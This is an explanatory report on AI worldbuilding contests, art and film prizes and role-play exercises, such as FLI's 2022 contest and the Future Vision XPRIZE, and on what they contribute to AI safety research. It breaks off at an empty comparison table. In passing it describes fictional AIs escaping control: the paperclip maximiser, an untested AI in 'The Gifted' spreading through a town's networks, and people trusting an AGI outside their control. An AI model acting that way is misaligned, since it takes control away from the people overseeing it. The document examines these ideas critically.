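# Scenario and vision-setting exercises about the future of AI, and what they contribute to safety research

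## What are scenario and vision-setting exercises about AI, and why do people run them?

Scenario and vision-setting exercises about artificial intelligence (AI) are organised attempts to imagine in detail how advanced AI could develop and what life would be like afterwards. Some are contests with prize money in which teams design a future society or make a short film. Others bring people together to act as presidents and company heads while a crisis unfolds. Most organisers are research institutes, charities and university groups, and many hope to make the arrival of very capable AI less dangerous.

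### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though organisers differ on how capable it must be. In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, about a contest it ran, Yelizarova described AGI as AI at least as good as a human in every task. Anyone imagining a future with AGI in this stricter sense has to assume that work stays human only if people choose to keep it so, while the looser definition also allows some skilled work to stay human because machines are bad at it.

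Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system could still be very bad at many things that people do easily. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years. The speed a writer chooses affects much of any scenario, since governments can negotiate a treaty in years but hardly in weeks. While building its scenario set *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, considered an extremely fast takeoff in which a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research and development to superintelligence in less than a month.

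Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, whether or not those goals are good. The Centre for Future Generations also uses a stricter notion, "scalable alignment", which requires methods that still work once humans can no longer give the system accurate feedback. Safety research includes both this technical work and research on governance, such as treaties, standards and company rules, as long as the aim is to prevent serious harm from AI.

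A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold, without the claim that they will. In practice people use the word more loosely. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a typology of futures studies, notes that it can mean either a picture of a future state or the story of how the world got there, and that many practitioners also use it for forecasts. The difference between picture and story matters a lot for AI, because a picture of 2045 with cured diseases and obedient machines doesn't explain how people kept the machines obedient, which is the hard part.

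Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed and consistent imagined world, with its history, institutions and daily life. Novelists and film studios developed the craft so that every story set in a world would obey the same rules. The organiser of a worldbuilding contest usually sets ground rules, which are assumptions about the future that entrants must accept. A hackathon is an event, usually lasting one to three days, in which teams produce a prototype or proposal for judging. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated role-play in which participants act for governments, companies or AI systems as a situation develops. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes one such game, since developed as Intelligence Rising.

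### Exploring, wishing and persuading

An exploratory scenario starts from the present and describes what could happen. One example is *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, whose method the Centre for Future Generations has published. The centre's staff listed 25 parameters that could sway important decisions, then cut them to nine that they judged reasonably independent of one another. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up its own research and development at least threefold, or whether a binding international safety agreement exists. This gave 512 combinations. The staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race without automated AI research, and grouped the rest into about ten archetypes, which they describe as "not predictive".

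A set of scenarios is useful if each scenario is internally consistent and the set covers the possibilities that a decision-maker would regret having missed. It matters little whether any single scenario comes true.

Plausibility is an unreliable part of that test, because people judge it by what they are used to. DeWeerd (1967) was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked for the American military. His talk *Political-Military Scenarios* retells a story from General Matthew Ridgway's memoirs. In 1940 Ridgway wrote an opening for a war game in which Japan attacked the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor by surprise. His fellow officers thought it too improbable to base a manoeuvre on. The attack came a year later. The story would be stronger evidence if anyone had counted the improbable openings that officers rejected and that never happened. DeWeerd advised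 putting relevance ahead of credibility where the two conflict, and saying openly when a scenario departs from what is likely.

That advice has a drawback, as the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios show. The staff left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and no large-scale misuse follows. They did so because they thought misuse was more useful for policymakers to read about and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they thought such futures unlikely. The choice is defensible, and they disclose it, but it means that readers can't infer how likely misuse is from the number of scenarios that include it.

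A vision, or normative scenario, starts from a desired future and asks how it could be reached. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest asked entrants to describe a 2045 with AGI that they would like to live in. Aguirre, one of its organisers, fully expected the real 2045 to be different, but argued that a society cannot know what to work towards without a picture of what it wants. A vision should therefore be judged by whether people other than its author would want to live there and whether the path from the present is plausible, and again not by its accuracy. In practice the second test matters more, because a pleasant society in which AI has ended poverty is easy to describe, but the description is informative only when the writer says who gave up what, and in which year, to bring it about.

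Other works are meant to persuade. For example, the maker of a short film commissioned to win support for a ban on autonomous weapons knows the conclusion beforehand and builds a future that leads viewers to it. The film succeeds if it changes what viewers believe or do, which has to be measured, ideally by comparing them with a similar group who did not see it. Its fairness to the facts has to be judged separately, since a misleading film may well persuade better than an honest one. Among the uses of military scenarios that DeWeerd listed, he called it far more dangerous and objectionable to write one to make a particular weapon or strategy look good.

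Real exercises mix these purposes. In *An updated scenario typology*, which is based on about 70 scenario studies, van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) concede that every scenario can justifiably be called normative, since it rests on its developers' values and interests. They still distinguish normative scenarios from other kinds. The distinction is worth keeping because without it an organiser can excuse a weak exploration by calling it a vision, or a weak vision by calling it publicity.

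### Where the method came from

Modern scenario work grew out of thinking about nuclear war. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, an acquaintance from the film industry, suggested calling them scenarios, according to strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*. Rosten may not have been the first to borrow the word from cinema, since DeWeerd recalled a general asking for the "scenario" of a recent military event in 1944. The European Environment Agency dates the formal tool to the late 1950s, when RAND researchers defined states of the world in which competing weapons systems or strategies would have to perform. *The Use of Scenarios*, an early account of the method from Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn later co-founded, already contains the standard reply to sceptics,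 which is that scenarios are not predictions and so cannot be dismissed for departing from a reality that nobody knows yet. The reply is reasonable, but it also makes bad scenarios hard to identify.

Royal Dutch Shell, the oil company, brought the method into business. Two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute in 1967, and Shell's planning department began a major set of its own in 1971. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Wack and Newland insisted that a scenario be plausible first of all, and avoided both the American school's habit of attaching probabilities and a parallel French school's focus on what ought to happen. During 1972 and early 1973, the planners warned that oil, then about $2 a barrel, could reach $10, and by 1975 it had reached $13. This is the method's most famous success, but the story calls for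 some caution. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the company's scenario archives, treats the foresight as Wack's own claim and argues that Shell also used scenarios to influence governments and the public. Even the admiring profile in strategy+business concedes that Shell often seemed to ignore its scenarios' warnings. The same oil shocks gave rise to backcasting, or working backwards from a desired future. Energy researchers started with a desirable energy system and analysed how feasible it was and what steps would lead there. According to *Integrated Backcasting*, by Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, John Robinson named the approach in 1982. His *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead, where extending present trends gives little guidance.

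### Four formats

Exercises about AI come in four main formats. The details vary from organiser to organiser, and the table gives the usual form of each.

| Format | Who takes part | How long it lasts | What it produces | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding contest | Teams or individuals from any field, including scientists, writers and artists | Weeks to months, up to a deadline | A description of a future world: typically a timeline, short stories, answers to set questions and a piece of art or other media | Judges chosen by the organiser, who award prizes |
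| Art or film contest | Professional and amateur artists and film-makers | Weeks to months, up to a deadline | Illustrations, short films or memes | A jury, sometimes together with a public vote |
| Hackathon | Small teams, often of students, programmers and early-career researchers | One to three days | A prototype or a written proposal | A panel, at or soon after the end of the event |
| Role-play (tabletop exercise) | From 3 to 70 people at the events that Avin and colleagues ran, with a facilitator | One session, typically of four to eight turns, each standing for a year or two | A played-out course of events and a discussion of it | Nobody awards a prize; the facilitator rules on what each action achieves, and players review their own performance afterwards |

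The formats leave different records. A contest produces documents or films that an outsider can examine years later. Most of what a role-play produces stays in the players' heads, and the written record may be a paragraph on the final state of the world. Van Notten and colleagues observe that in exploratory work the process often matters as much as the product, and that some groups discard the finished scenarios. Counting publications would therefore undervalue role-plays, and it might overvalue contests, since every entry is a document whether or not anybody uses it.

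### Why people run them

People write scenarios about AI partly because they lack past cases to study. Historians can study how countries handled electricity or the atom bomb, but no society has lived with superintelligence. The Hudson Institute recommended using scenarios as artificial case histories where real ones are lacking. It also said that writing a scenario forces analysts to deal with details they could easily avoid by staying abstract. For example, someone writing a scenario about AI regulation can't just say that governments will regulate it, but has to work out which ministry acts, on what evidence, and what the companies do the following week.

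Avin and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on simulation, argue that role-play in particular suits problems where the outcome depends on how several parties react to one another, the available options are poorly understood, and large organisations may have to work together. An expert thinking alone tends to follow a single line of events, but eight players with conflicting aims will force each other to consider alternatives.

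None of this yet connects an exercise to safer AI. Where the product is an idea or a proposal, the thing to look for is uptake, meaning documented use of the exercise's output in later research, funding or policy. Effects on people or on AI systems call for other evidence, such as tests before and after. There are five routes by which an exercise could help:

1. It could produce new ideas and threat models. A threat model is an account of who or what might cause harm, and by which steps.
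2. It could produce proposals for institutions. Anyone who has to explain how a good future came about must invent the agencies, treaties or company rules behind it, and some of those might be worth building.
3. It could train and recruit people, by letting officials and engineers rehearse decisions before they face them, or by drawing newcomers into safety work.
4. It could improve public understanding, since a film or a story may reach people who would never open a technical report.
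5. It could add to the text on which developers train later AI systems. Language models learn from enormous quantities of writing, much of it taken from the web, so a published story about how an AI behaves may end up among the material from which a future AI learns.

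## How does a worldbuilding contest get people to design a good future with AI?

The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest was open from 1 January to 15 April 2022. The organisers hoped for usable ideas as well as attractive pictures, so they fixed some facts about the future in advance and required entrants to supply the rest in a set format.

### The ground rules

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the post that announced the contest, gave seven assumptions that every entrant had to accept:

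- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- No major war or other global catastrophe has happened.
- The world is no dystopia, and its prospects are good.

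An entry also had to be plausible and aspirational, though it did not have to be the most probable course of events.

Most stories about AGI leave open whether things will go well. These rules require a good outcome, so entrants only have to work out how it happened. In a note added to the post on 21 January 2022, the institute said the rules should push entrants to work out how the world avoids wars, catastrophes and upsets of power as AGI arrives.

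The organisers explained their choices on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Yelizarova, who managed the contest, said 2045 was close enough for most people now living to expect to see it. Aguirre said they kept geopolitics close to the present because they wanted AI to be the one big change. He conceded there was some tension between a technology that can replace most human labour and a world that still looks familiar, and thought resolving it was part of the entrants' job.

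### What entrants had to produce

An entry consisted of answers to set questions, a timeline, two short stories and a piece of art or other media. The parts had to be consistent with one another, and this requirement did more to make entrants think than any single part.

Entrants had to answer 14 questions, nearly all in under 250 words. They first had to explain how their world had kept AGI safe and under control, given that it had existed for years and humans were still alive. An entrant could answer in one sentence that an international agency inspects every powerful AI system before anyone may switch it on, but that would leave nearly all the details unspecified.

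The timeline makes it harder to stop there. Entrants had to give two events and one figure for each year from 2022 to 2045, 72 items in all. Our entrant now has to pick a year for the agency's founding, which should come before AGI, and the ground rules place AGI in 2040 at the latest. The entrant must also explain what persuaded the US and Chinese governments to let inspectors in. An accident would have to be bad enough to frighten both governments but fall short of a global catastrophe, which the rules exclude. The yearly figure could be the share of the world's computing power that the agency can inspect. If that share is 30% in 2039, the entrant has to work out what to do about the other 70%. The institute disqualified timelines that covered fewer than ten years and marked down other incomplete ones.

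Several of the remaining questions tested the same answer in other ways. Entrants had to say whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest, how the world had avoided an arms race, and who held power in the United States, the European Union and China. They also had to name human rights that were less secure than in 2022, both for Americans and for people in a second country. An agency that can look inside every large computer would presumably take away some privacy, so an entrant who imagined one had to address that loss or explain why it didn't happen. For other questions, entrants had to give numbers, such as the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%.

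Entrants then wrote stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about one day in somebody's life in 2045. Writing a story can expose problems that a 250-word answer hides. Aguirre gave the example of a character who gets into a self-driving car. The writer has to decide who owns the car and whether it reports a passenger who has been drinking, details that an essay on the future of transport could leave out. Similarly, an entrant writing about an inspector at work might realise halfway through that no human inspector could understand an AI more capable than herself. The inspector would need another AI to explain it to her, and the safety of the whole world would then depend on that second system.

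The media piece, which could be a picture, a video or music of up to five minutes, contributed least to the safety question. It was meant to make the world vivid for an audience. Several people who commented on the launch post disliked the requirement because they could write but not draw or compose. One planned to keep prompting an image generator until it produced something decent.

In 250 words, an entrant can name an institution and say roughly what it does, but can't explain an alignment method well enough for an expert to check it. The contest therefore suited ideas about governance better than technical ones, and entrants could answer the safety question by simply describing the outcome they hoped for. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum described two of the finalists in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022). In one world, people trust an AGI outside their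 direct control that has declared its love for every soul. In the other, the AGIs are kind because people brought them up like children. Neither answer explains how to build such an AI.

### Entries, judges and money

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 352 people from 44 countries entered in 144 teams. Teams averaged about 2.4 people, so many must have had only one or two members.

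Reviewers first read all the entries, then passed the best to a panel of judges (Jones, 2022, *FLI April 2022 Newsletter*). The judges included Allison Duettmann, president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that later ran its own worldbuilding contests. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced twenty finalists and five honourable mentions. Each entry appeared online with a feedback form, and Yelizarova had said that the judges would use the public's comments in ranking the finalists. The winners were due on 15 June but were announced at the end of the month.

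Published figures for the prize fund conflict. The launch post listed one prize of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, for a total of $60,000. The judges could also award up to five more prizes of $2,000 each, for a maximum of $70,000. But the same post advertised a purse of more than $100,000, and IEEE Spectrum reported one of up to $140,000.

The explanation is almost certainly a rule that Aguirre described in the podcast. He wanted people to work in teams, and splitting a fixed prize would have discouraged them, so the institute increased the prize with team size and doubled it for a team of five. Doubling $70,000 gives $140,000, so that figure was the maximum, which the institute would have paid if teams of five had won every prize.

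It is unclear how much the institute paid in prizes. At least one winning team was large. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) that its joint team with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had won a second prize, and it later named seven members. If the institute awarded every ranked prize and at least doubled that team's prize, it paid $70,000 or more. Most teams were small, so the total was probably well under $140,000.

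### What the organisers hoped to get

The Future of Life Institute said in the launch post that it wanted to get people thinking about the future in more positive terms, find inspiration for its policy work and projects, meet possible collaborators from outside its network, and improve its messaging.

The first goal rests on the view that the media mostly show dystopias and that hardly anyone works on what a good future would contain. Yelizarova argued that good futures are also harder to imagine, because their writers have to solve problems that the writer of a dystopia can leave unsolved. This seems right, and it is the best argument for the contest's elaborate form. The second goal follows, since some of those solutions might also work in the real world. The institute supported this by claiming that an earlier worldbuilding event, in 2019, had led to some of its policy initiatives.

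The institute was looking for collaborators, both technical people it would not otherwise meet and artists, of whom it knew few. Entries came from many countries, and a team from Nairobi reached the final. The judges also rewarded people already in the field, giving a second prize to researchers at two Cambridge centres that studied the risks of AI.

The fourth goal came from the organisers' fear that a very vivid picture of disaster makes people react to the possibility, however unlikely, and turn against the technology altogether. They knew the standard advice to pair a warning with a positive message, but felt that they had few concrete positive messages about AGI.

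The launch post set no targets for these goals and no way of measuring them. That matters least for collaborators, who are easy to count, and more for the hope of changing how people feel about the future, because an organiser can easily believe it has succeeded when entrants enjoyed themselves.

### Do the rules contradict themselves?

The Future of Life Institute's launch post drew 55 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Some commenters just offered congratulations, while others together gave the most detailed criticism of the contest before it took place.

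Most commenters used account names. The organisers' replies came from an account called aaguirre. The forum's record of its posts, *All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*, includes an e-mail address at the institute under the first name Anthony, so the account was Aguirre's. The harshest critic was a user called Czynski. Another user, kokotajlod, made the "easy mode" objection described below.

The first complaint was about how fast AI would take off. One commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, bringing a singularity, a burst of change too fast and deep for anyone to see past. If so, no plausible entry could follow the rules, which called for a world that has had AGI for five years but is still changing sector by sector, with the United States, the European Union and China in balance. Czynski went further, arguing that even a slow takeoff would upset geopolitics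 and transform most industries at once, so the rules required a world with no takeoff at all.

Another commenter replied that a story set five years after AGI could still take place before the singularity if takeoff is slow. On one well-known definition, a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years means growing by about 9% a year, roughly twice the normal rate. If we call the technology that produces this growth AGI, and it arrives halfway through the eight years, four years of that doubling remain. The two-year doubling comes after that, so at least six years pass between AGI and the singularity.

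The calculation works, but it depends on using the word AGI loosely, and it addresses only half of the complaint. Czynski replied that growth at this rate would still massively disrupt world politics. It probably would, but the rules called for an uneasy balance and no major war, which leaves room for a lot of disruption.

Aguirre defended the scenario by saying that the organisers had wanted it to be interesting but not too interesting. They had varied one thing at a time, adding AGI and keeping much of the rest of the world as it was, and did not claim that this was the most likely outcome. He also cited the forecasting website Metaculus, where users at the time gave about a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than 60 months. A user called mako yass doubted that such forecasts mean much, because people who expect a singularity have little reason to care about their score after it. Aguirre answered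 that Metaculus forecasters do not tie up any stake and that the best of them know the arguments. But mako yass also pointed out that the site was less than ten years old, so nobody on it had a record with questions that take decades to settle. This seems a fair reason not to rely on the 20% figure.

Even if the figure is right, the rules described a future that forecasters gave about a one in five chance. This is acceptable in an exploratory exercise as long as readers know it. Varying one thing at a time is harder to defend, because it works only if the things held fixed don't depend on the thing being varied, and the critics' point was that geopolitics depends on AGI.

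Some people saw ways to satisfy the rules even with a fast takeoff. A commenter who intended to enter, and assumed that AGI would arrive abruptly and be very hard to align, called the five-year rule easy to get past. One of the critics suggested that people with an aligned superintelligence might ask it to release new technology slowly, to avoid shocking them, and to leave many decisions to the old governments out of respect for their wishes. But such a world moves all the difficulty into the years before 2040, when somebody has to align the superintelligence.

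A commenter with no connection to the institute pointed out that an entry could follow every rule even if its civilisation had not solved alignment. The timeline stops in 2045, so every story could look good even if the civilisation would lose control of its AI in 2050. The commenter thought this outcome quite likely in reality, though the judges would presumably mark down such an entry as not very aspirational.

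### The "easy mode" objection

The objection from kokotajlod is the more serious one because it does not depend on anyone's view of takeoff. How well the future goes depends partly on things that people can't influence much, such as the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, and whether there are warning shots (accidents that alert people before it is too late). A writer who has to reach a happy ending will be tempted to make the most convenient assumption about each of these. The stories will then be too optimistic about things that no policy can change, and anyone who uses them as a guide will choose the wrong policies.

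The comment used COVID as an example. Suppose people had been asked in January 2020 to write hopeful stories about the coming pandemic, in which few die and the economy barely suffers. Their stories would make the virus less infectious and less deadly than it really was, masks and vaccines more effective, and people more willing to obey lockdowns. A government that planned from these stories might then order a lockdown just strict enough for the mild virus they described. With the real virus, that lockdown would do great economic and psychological damage and save few lives. The harm in this example came from the false background facts the writers used to reach a hopeful outcome, not from the goal of few deaths, which everybody shared.

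The proposed remedy was to tell entrants to describe realistic background conditions first, and then a series of actions that lead from those conditions to a good future. The actions could be extremely difficult, since a difficult plan still gives people something to aim for. Entrants would be cheating only if they reached the good future by assuming the obstacles away. Later kokotajlod suggested that judges consider how realistic the background was, and said it was even more important to warn the people who planned to learn from the entries.

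Aguirre agreed with the main point. He wrote that he was interested in futures that turn out well because of agency rather than luck, and he promised to consider adjusting the rules. Little seems to have changed. The Future of Life Institute's contest page, updated after the winners were known, has the same seven ground rules and no instruction about background conditions.

Jackson Wagner, a finalist who identifies his entry in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, has provided some evidence on whether the worry was justified. His entry described a world that governs itself better with the help of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He later wrote in the launch thread that he had played on easy mode himself by making the adoption of these markets look effortless, when he thought it was a long shot that would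 take many people a lot of hard work. This is a milder fault than the one kokotajlod had in mind, because people can choose to adopt an institution. Still, it hides how much work the plan would take, which is what a reader most needs to know.

Wagner was also surprised by how gloomy many of the entries were. They featured overbearing corporations and climate trouble, but many were optimistic about alignment, apparently because the writers did not realise it was a hard problem. This is one contestant's impression and not a count. If it is accurate, many entrants never thought about how hard alignment would be, rather than deliberately assuming it would be easy, even though the contest asked them how AGI stayed safe.

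Czynski was more hostile and thought the goals themselves were bad. Czynski argued that the institute should not use fiction to choose projects, because fiction is not evidence, and that advertising a familiar future would be a lie, because any truly good future would seem frightening to people today. The commenter without ties to the institute replied that a specific and unlikely story can still be a good way to state a goal, much as a rocket company's business plan sounds like science fiction until the company carries it out. The commenter thought it was fine to write about a good outcome with a 30% chance, but granted that a story about one with a 0.001% chance may well mislead people into thinking it likely. Aguirre agreed with most of this.

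The easy-mode remedy would have taken the organisers very little effort, but someone has to say what the realistic background is, and experts disagree widely about takeoff and alignment. The thread did not resolve this difficulty. If the organisers chose a single assumption for each, they would only replace the entrants' optimism with their own opinion. It might work better to have each entrant state how hard they assumed alignment would be and what would happen to their world if it turned out harder.

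### Foresight's later version

The Foresight Institute has continued the format on a smaller scale through Existential Hope, its programme on positive futures. It ran a worldbuilding challenge about 2045 and interviewed the winners in its *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* podcast. It then made a free online course with the Future of Life Institute, which it introduced in another episode, *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*. The course takes about an hour and a half and shows participants how to build a world step by step. Its guest lecturers include Aguirre, Helen Toner on who gets to decide about AI, and Anton Korinek on jobs.

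In 2026, Existential Hope announced a $10,000 AI Futures Challenge on its *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page. The contest was open to anyone aged 16 or over who had completed the course. Entrants could work alone or in teams and use AI tools.

| | Future of Life Institute, 2022 | Foresight Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Year imagined | 2045 | 2035 |
| Preparation | Optional workshops | Compulsory free course |
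| Prizes | $60,000, plus up to $10,000 at the judges' discretion and more for teams | $10,000 |
| First prize | $20,000 for an individual | $5,000 |
| Who judged | A panel, after a first review and a period of public comment | Existential Hope's own team |

The challenge closed on 30 June, and Existential Hope planned to name the winners in mid-July. It is unclear who won or how many people entered. The programme's gallery had ten pages of worlds around the deadline, but these included work from other people who had taken the course and a test of the submission form.

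Existential Hope published four criteria: imagination, ambition grounded in reality, coherence and hopefulness. Under the second, a world should stay close enough to the present that a reader could trace a path to it. This partly answers the easy-mode objection, as does setting the world in 2035, because nine years leave less room for convenient developments than 23. But a path can be easy to trace and still start from the assumption that alignment was simple, and the announcement invited that assumption by asking people to imagine a future in which AI has gone right. Besides the main award, there were $1,000 prizes for the best visuals, transformative technology, transformed sector and institution, and for the most inspiring vision, but none for the best account of how people kept AI safe.

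## How do illustration, film and meme contests about AI work?

Entries in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest included a picture, video or piece of music alongside a timeline and stories, while in an art contest the artwork is the entire entry. Entrants to art contests have to get one idea across to an audience, but they don't have to work out how their future came about.

*The Great Plan*, by the German writer Karl von Wendt, was one of the winners of a 2024 contest for art about the dangers of superintelligence, though it leaves much unexplained. In the story, a president announces a plan to an ecstatic audience. The people who have to carry it out wonder what all the new data centres are for, and why nobody may ask. The audience never learns what the plan is. This would be a serious gap in a worldbuilding contest, where von Wendt would have had to say who gave an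 AI so much authority, in which year, and why no parliament objected. In this story, the gap serves the single idea that people may be unable to understand what a superintelligence decides. The story can convey that idea very well, but it doesn't give anyone a way to judge how likely it is.

### Contests that ask for warnings

The Future of Life Institute ran the Superintelligence Imagined contest from 31 May to 31 August 2024. Entrants could use any medium, but every entry had to help an audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The institute had already given much of the answer in its brief on the *Superintelligence Imagined* page, where it wrote that people who create agents more capable than themselves in every way should expect to lose control by default.

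The contest received more than 180 entries. The institute had planned five prizes of $10,000, but its staff liked one film so much that they added a grand prize of $20,000. Another seven entries received honourable mentions without prize money.

Nine judges scored the entries. The most important criterion was how well an entry conveyed the risks to its intended audience. The others were scientific accuracy and plausibility, and how easily the work could spread. The judges seem to have taken ease of spreading seriously, since they told the makers of a 34-minute film and an 80-minute animation that their works were too long. Neither won money. Most of the judges worked in communications, art, ethics or compliance, so they were better placed to tell whether an audience would understand a message than to catch a technical mistake.

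The grand prize went to *Writing Doom*, a short film by the British film-maker Suzy Shepherd. It follows the writers of a television series who have to make a superintelligence the next season's villain. A newcomer with a PhD in machine learning helps them work out how and why such a system might turn against people. This is a clever way to explain the subject because the other writers can ask a sceptical viewer's questions. One judge singled out the film's version of the paperclip maximiser, which uses chess. In the original thought experiment, which illustrates how an AI can do enormous harm without hating anyone, somebody tells a very capable AI to make paperclips and it turns everything within reach into them, including people.

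But the writers in the film have been hired to produce a villain, so they can argue about how the AI becomes dangerous but not about whether it does. The contest had the same bias, and entrants weren't asked for remedies. A viewer could come away understanding the threat well but with no idea what anyone might do about it.

Illustrators competed against film-makers and game designers. A six-person team called Effct won $10,000 for six magazine covers from the future, each about a different danger of superintelligence. A cover has room for a picture and a few words, so the team put its explanations and references in accompanying notes. One judge imagined showing the covers at large scale or posting them on social media. More people would see them that way, but the notes could easily get lost, and people would then see an alarming picture without the evidence for it. The contest rewarded both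 accuracy and ease of spreading, which are hard to combine in a single image.

The institute's next contest, Keep the Future Human, was closer to a campaign. It takes its name from an essay by Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, who argues that humanity should "close the gates" on AGI and superintelligence. According to Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* page, entrants had to explore the essay's key ideas, help them reach more people and motivate real-world action. Suggested entries ranged from a comic-book version of the essay to a plank for a political party's platform. Submissions closed on 30 November 2025.

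Aguirre and his colleagues judged the entries themselves. Their first criterion was how well a work engaged with the essay and served the goals of the contest, and the other two were craft and accessibility. They dropped the separate criterion of scientific accuracy that the 2024 contest had used, so an entrant who faithfully illustrated a mistake in the essay would not have lost marks for it.

The organisers also strongly emphasised distribution. They counted an entrant's plan for reaching an audience as part of the entry, offered $500 grants to promote the best works, and required winners to publish within the 48 hours before the results. Anyone who recruited another entrant received a $30 voucher.

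The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reports the results. From more than 300 submissions, the judges chose five grand prize winners, ten runners-up and nine special prize winners, who together received over $100,000. Three of the grand prizes went to games, and the other two went to an animated explainer and *The Button*, a short story about an alignment researcher at a leading AI company who is terrified that her company will win the race to AGI.

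One of the games, *The AI After Tomorrow* by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a cooperative board game in which two players have to discover four "Solutions" that contain an AGI before six "Consequences" occur. Players learn that containment needs cooperation and that time is short. They can't learn whether the solutions would work, because the rules guarantee that they do. In another, *The Alignment Game* by Radina Kraeva, the player makes seven policy decisions and reaches one of six futures. Here too, the designer decided what each choice leads to, and players may mistake her opinion for something they discovered themselves.

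Games in general have this problem. Justin Liang, a judge in the 2024 contest, noticed it when he reviewed *Ctrl+Cmd*, in which the player runs an AI company. He praised the interface but complained that nearly every technological advance in the game seemed to make society worse off, and that he could not follow how risks led to harms. Unlike a filmmaker, a game's designer has to write down causes and effects, so a game can be almost as demanding as worldbuilding if judges check them.

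### Contests that ask for hope

The Foresight Institute offered $10,000 for the best meme conveying a positive and scientifically grounded vision of the future. elte (2025) posted a copy of the announcement, *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, to a forum on 24 September 2025. The judges included Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress.

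The Foresight Institute used the word "meme" broadly, to include metaphors and short explanations. Its examples included the comparison of AGI to nuclear weapons, and "stochastic parrots", a name for language models that suggests they repeat patterns without understanding them. The institute argued that memes influence how people think and that most of the common ones are gloomy. It listed the paperclip maximiser, *Black Mirror*, *1984* and P(doom), which is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In a longer version, *Announcing the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, it added that our imagination and options narrow when all our reference points are dystopian.

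The diagnosis seems roughly right, but the gloomy examples come with an argument, which a prize can't easily supply for the hopeful ones. The argument in the paperclip maximiser is that a capable machine given a careless goal will pursue it at everyone's expense. The hopeful futures on the institute's list, such as abundant clean energy and the end of infectious disease, are outcomes, and a sentence or a picture has little room to explain how they came about.

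The Future Vision XPRIZE had far more money. XPRIZE is an American foundation that runs competitions for inventors, and its founder, Peter Diamandis, created this one for film-makers. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* asked for a three-minute film or trailer, and a written outline of up to 12 pages, showing a "compelling, hopeful" future made possible by technology. The winner would receive $100,000 in cash and $2.5 million towards a feature film. Four other finalists would receive $100,000 each.

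Internshala's *Sci-Fi film competition*, a listing on an Indian careers site, said hopeful films could include villains and real losses as long as humanity figured things out in the end. Kelley and Inteligencia's *Future Vision XPRIZE*, a post on an innovation blog, listed the main points of the brief as technology that solves problems, people who thrive, a future worth building and a story that moves its audience. Neither account addresses whether the technology could work or how people would keep it safe.

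Accounts differed on how much AI film-makers could use. Fortune's reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, wrote that the films had to be human and not AI-driven. Diamandis told him something narrower, that he did not want an AI to write the script and make the film with no human involved. Observer, an American news site, reported that film-makers could use AI for anything except the script. XPRIZE's announcement allowed any production tools, including AI.

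The Future Vision XPRIZE received over 2,500 entries, and on 25 September 2026 the grand prize went to *The Gifted*, by an independent film-maker who calls himself Jeff Synthesized. He made it alone, with the help of AI, according to *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*, an Albanian report based on coverage in the trade paper Deadline. In the plot summary in *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her messages, her voice and her diary. The AI that wakes up never gives orders and only asks questions. It spreads through the town's networks and quietly looks after everyone.

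The AI in the film asks before it acts, which leaves decisions with people, and many safety researchers would welcome an assistant like that. But in the same plot, a child working alone creates an untested AI that gets into the networks of a whole town. With a different ending, this could have won a prize in Superintelligence Imagined. The outcome depends on the AI's intentions, and the published plot gives no reason for its good intentions beyond the boy's love for his mother. Some finalists in the 2022 worldbuilding contest relied on love in much the same way. Three minutes is very little time to explain alignment, and the feature film may do better.

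The table compares the rules of the four contests.

| | Superintelligence Imagined | Keep the Future Human | Existential Hope Meme Prize | Future Vision XPRIZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
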